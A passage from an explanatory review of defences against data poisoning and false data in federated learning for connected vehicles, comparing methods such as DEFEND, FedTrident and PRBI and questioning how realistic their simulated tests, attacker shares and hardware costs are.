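This explains why a low-cost defence can deter attackers, but it is of limited use to a carmaker. The costs must be in the same units as the probabilities, so someone has to decide how much a failed detection matters. A filter that runs once in every car would also probably be on all the time, rather than 71 per cent of the time. Most importantly, the modelled attacker can only choose whether to attack. A real attacker could also vary the overwritten values to avoid near-duplicates, which would raise r_D.

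A May 2026 comparison of aggregation rules for intrusion detection on in-vehicle network data found that no rule was best against all attacks. Lam and colleagues (2026) report robustness only while most participants are honest. Both results agree with the tests on other data.

| Method | No anomaly labels | No trusted data | Raw data stay on board | No full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFEND and FedTrident | yes | only without the check on the merged model | yes | yes |
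| LossFusion | yes | no | yes, if the server collects its own set | yes |
| Relabelling of messages | yes | each car trusts its own malicious labels | yes | yes |

### False data while driving

Cars can also share what they perceive, so that one car can learn from another about a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. A malicious car could add false objects to the data it shares or leave out real ones. PRBI, a defence from 2026, checks the shared data against the previous frame and needs about 2.5 verifications per frame. It protects a trained model's inputs during driving, so it would not keep poisoned updates out of training or remove a backdoor.

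### How realistic the tests are

All of these are simulations, although the road images are real.

| Study | Data | Vehicles | Changes during training | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFEND | road photographs | 100, of which 30 poisoned | the server excludes cars | always flips the same label |
| FedTrident | road photographs | 100, of which 30 poisoned | the server excludes cars | may switch to another label |
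| Garg and colleagues | road photographs | 40, of which 4 malicious | new images in every round | stays close to honest models |
| Sagduyu and colleagues | simulated messages | 40 poisoned in the main example of the game | links between vehicles | attacks or doesn't |

No cars in the road-image tests join late, lose their connection or leave before the server can judge them. The way the researchers divided the images also makes the task easier. Garg and colleagues distributed them at random and acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because consecutive images from one car show similar surroundings and weather. Liu and Papadimitratos gave the cars different mixes of classes, but one car's pictures of ice could still come from many places. In a real fleet, they would come from the same few roads and the same camera, so honest updates would probably differ more from one another.

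The only measurements on hardware suitable for a car are of the finished model. On a small NVIDIA computer, Liu and Papadimitratos found that the six networks took between 10 and 51 milliseconds to classify an image. They did not measure training or energy use on that computer. As a rough estimate, if training on an image takes three times as long as classifying it, the fastest network would need just under a minute for three passes through 588 images. Twelve rounds would then take about ten minutes of computing and transfer roughly a gigabyte per car. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for models of this size.

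The share of attackers is probably the least realistic part of these tests. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered 0.1 per cent a plausible limit for poisoned participants, but the road-surface tests used 30 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, 98 out of 100 rounds with 20 cars would contain no attacker. LFighter, DEFEND and FedTrident would still drop a cluster of cars in each of those rounds, and DEFEND and FedTrident would also lower the ratings of the cars in it. With DEFEND's settings, honest cars would lose more rating than they gained if the dropped cluster held over a fifth of the cars on average, and the server would gradually exclude them. FedTrident's tests included a fleet without attackers, but the paper reports only that attack success stayed low, and not how many honest cars the server had excluded by the end, which a carmaker would also need to know.
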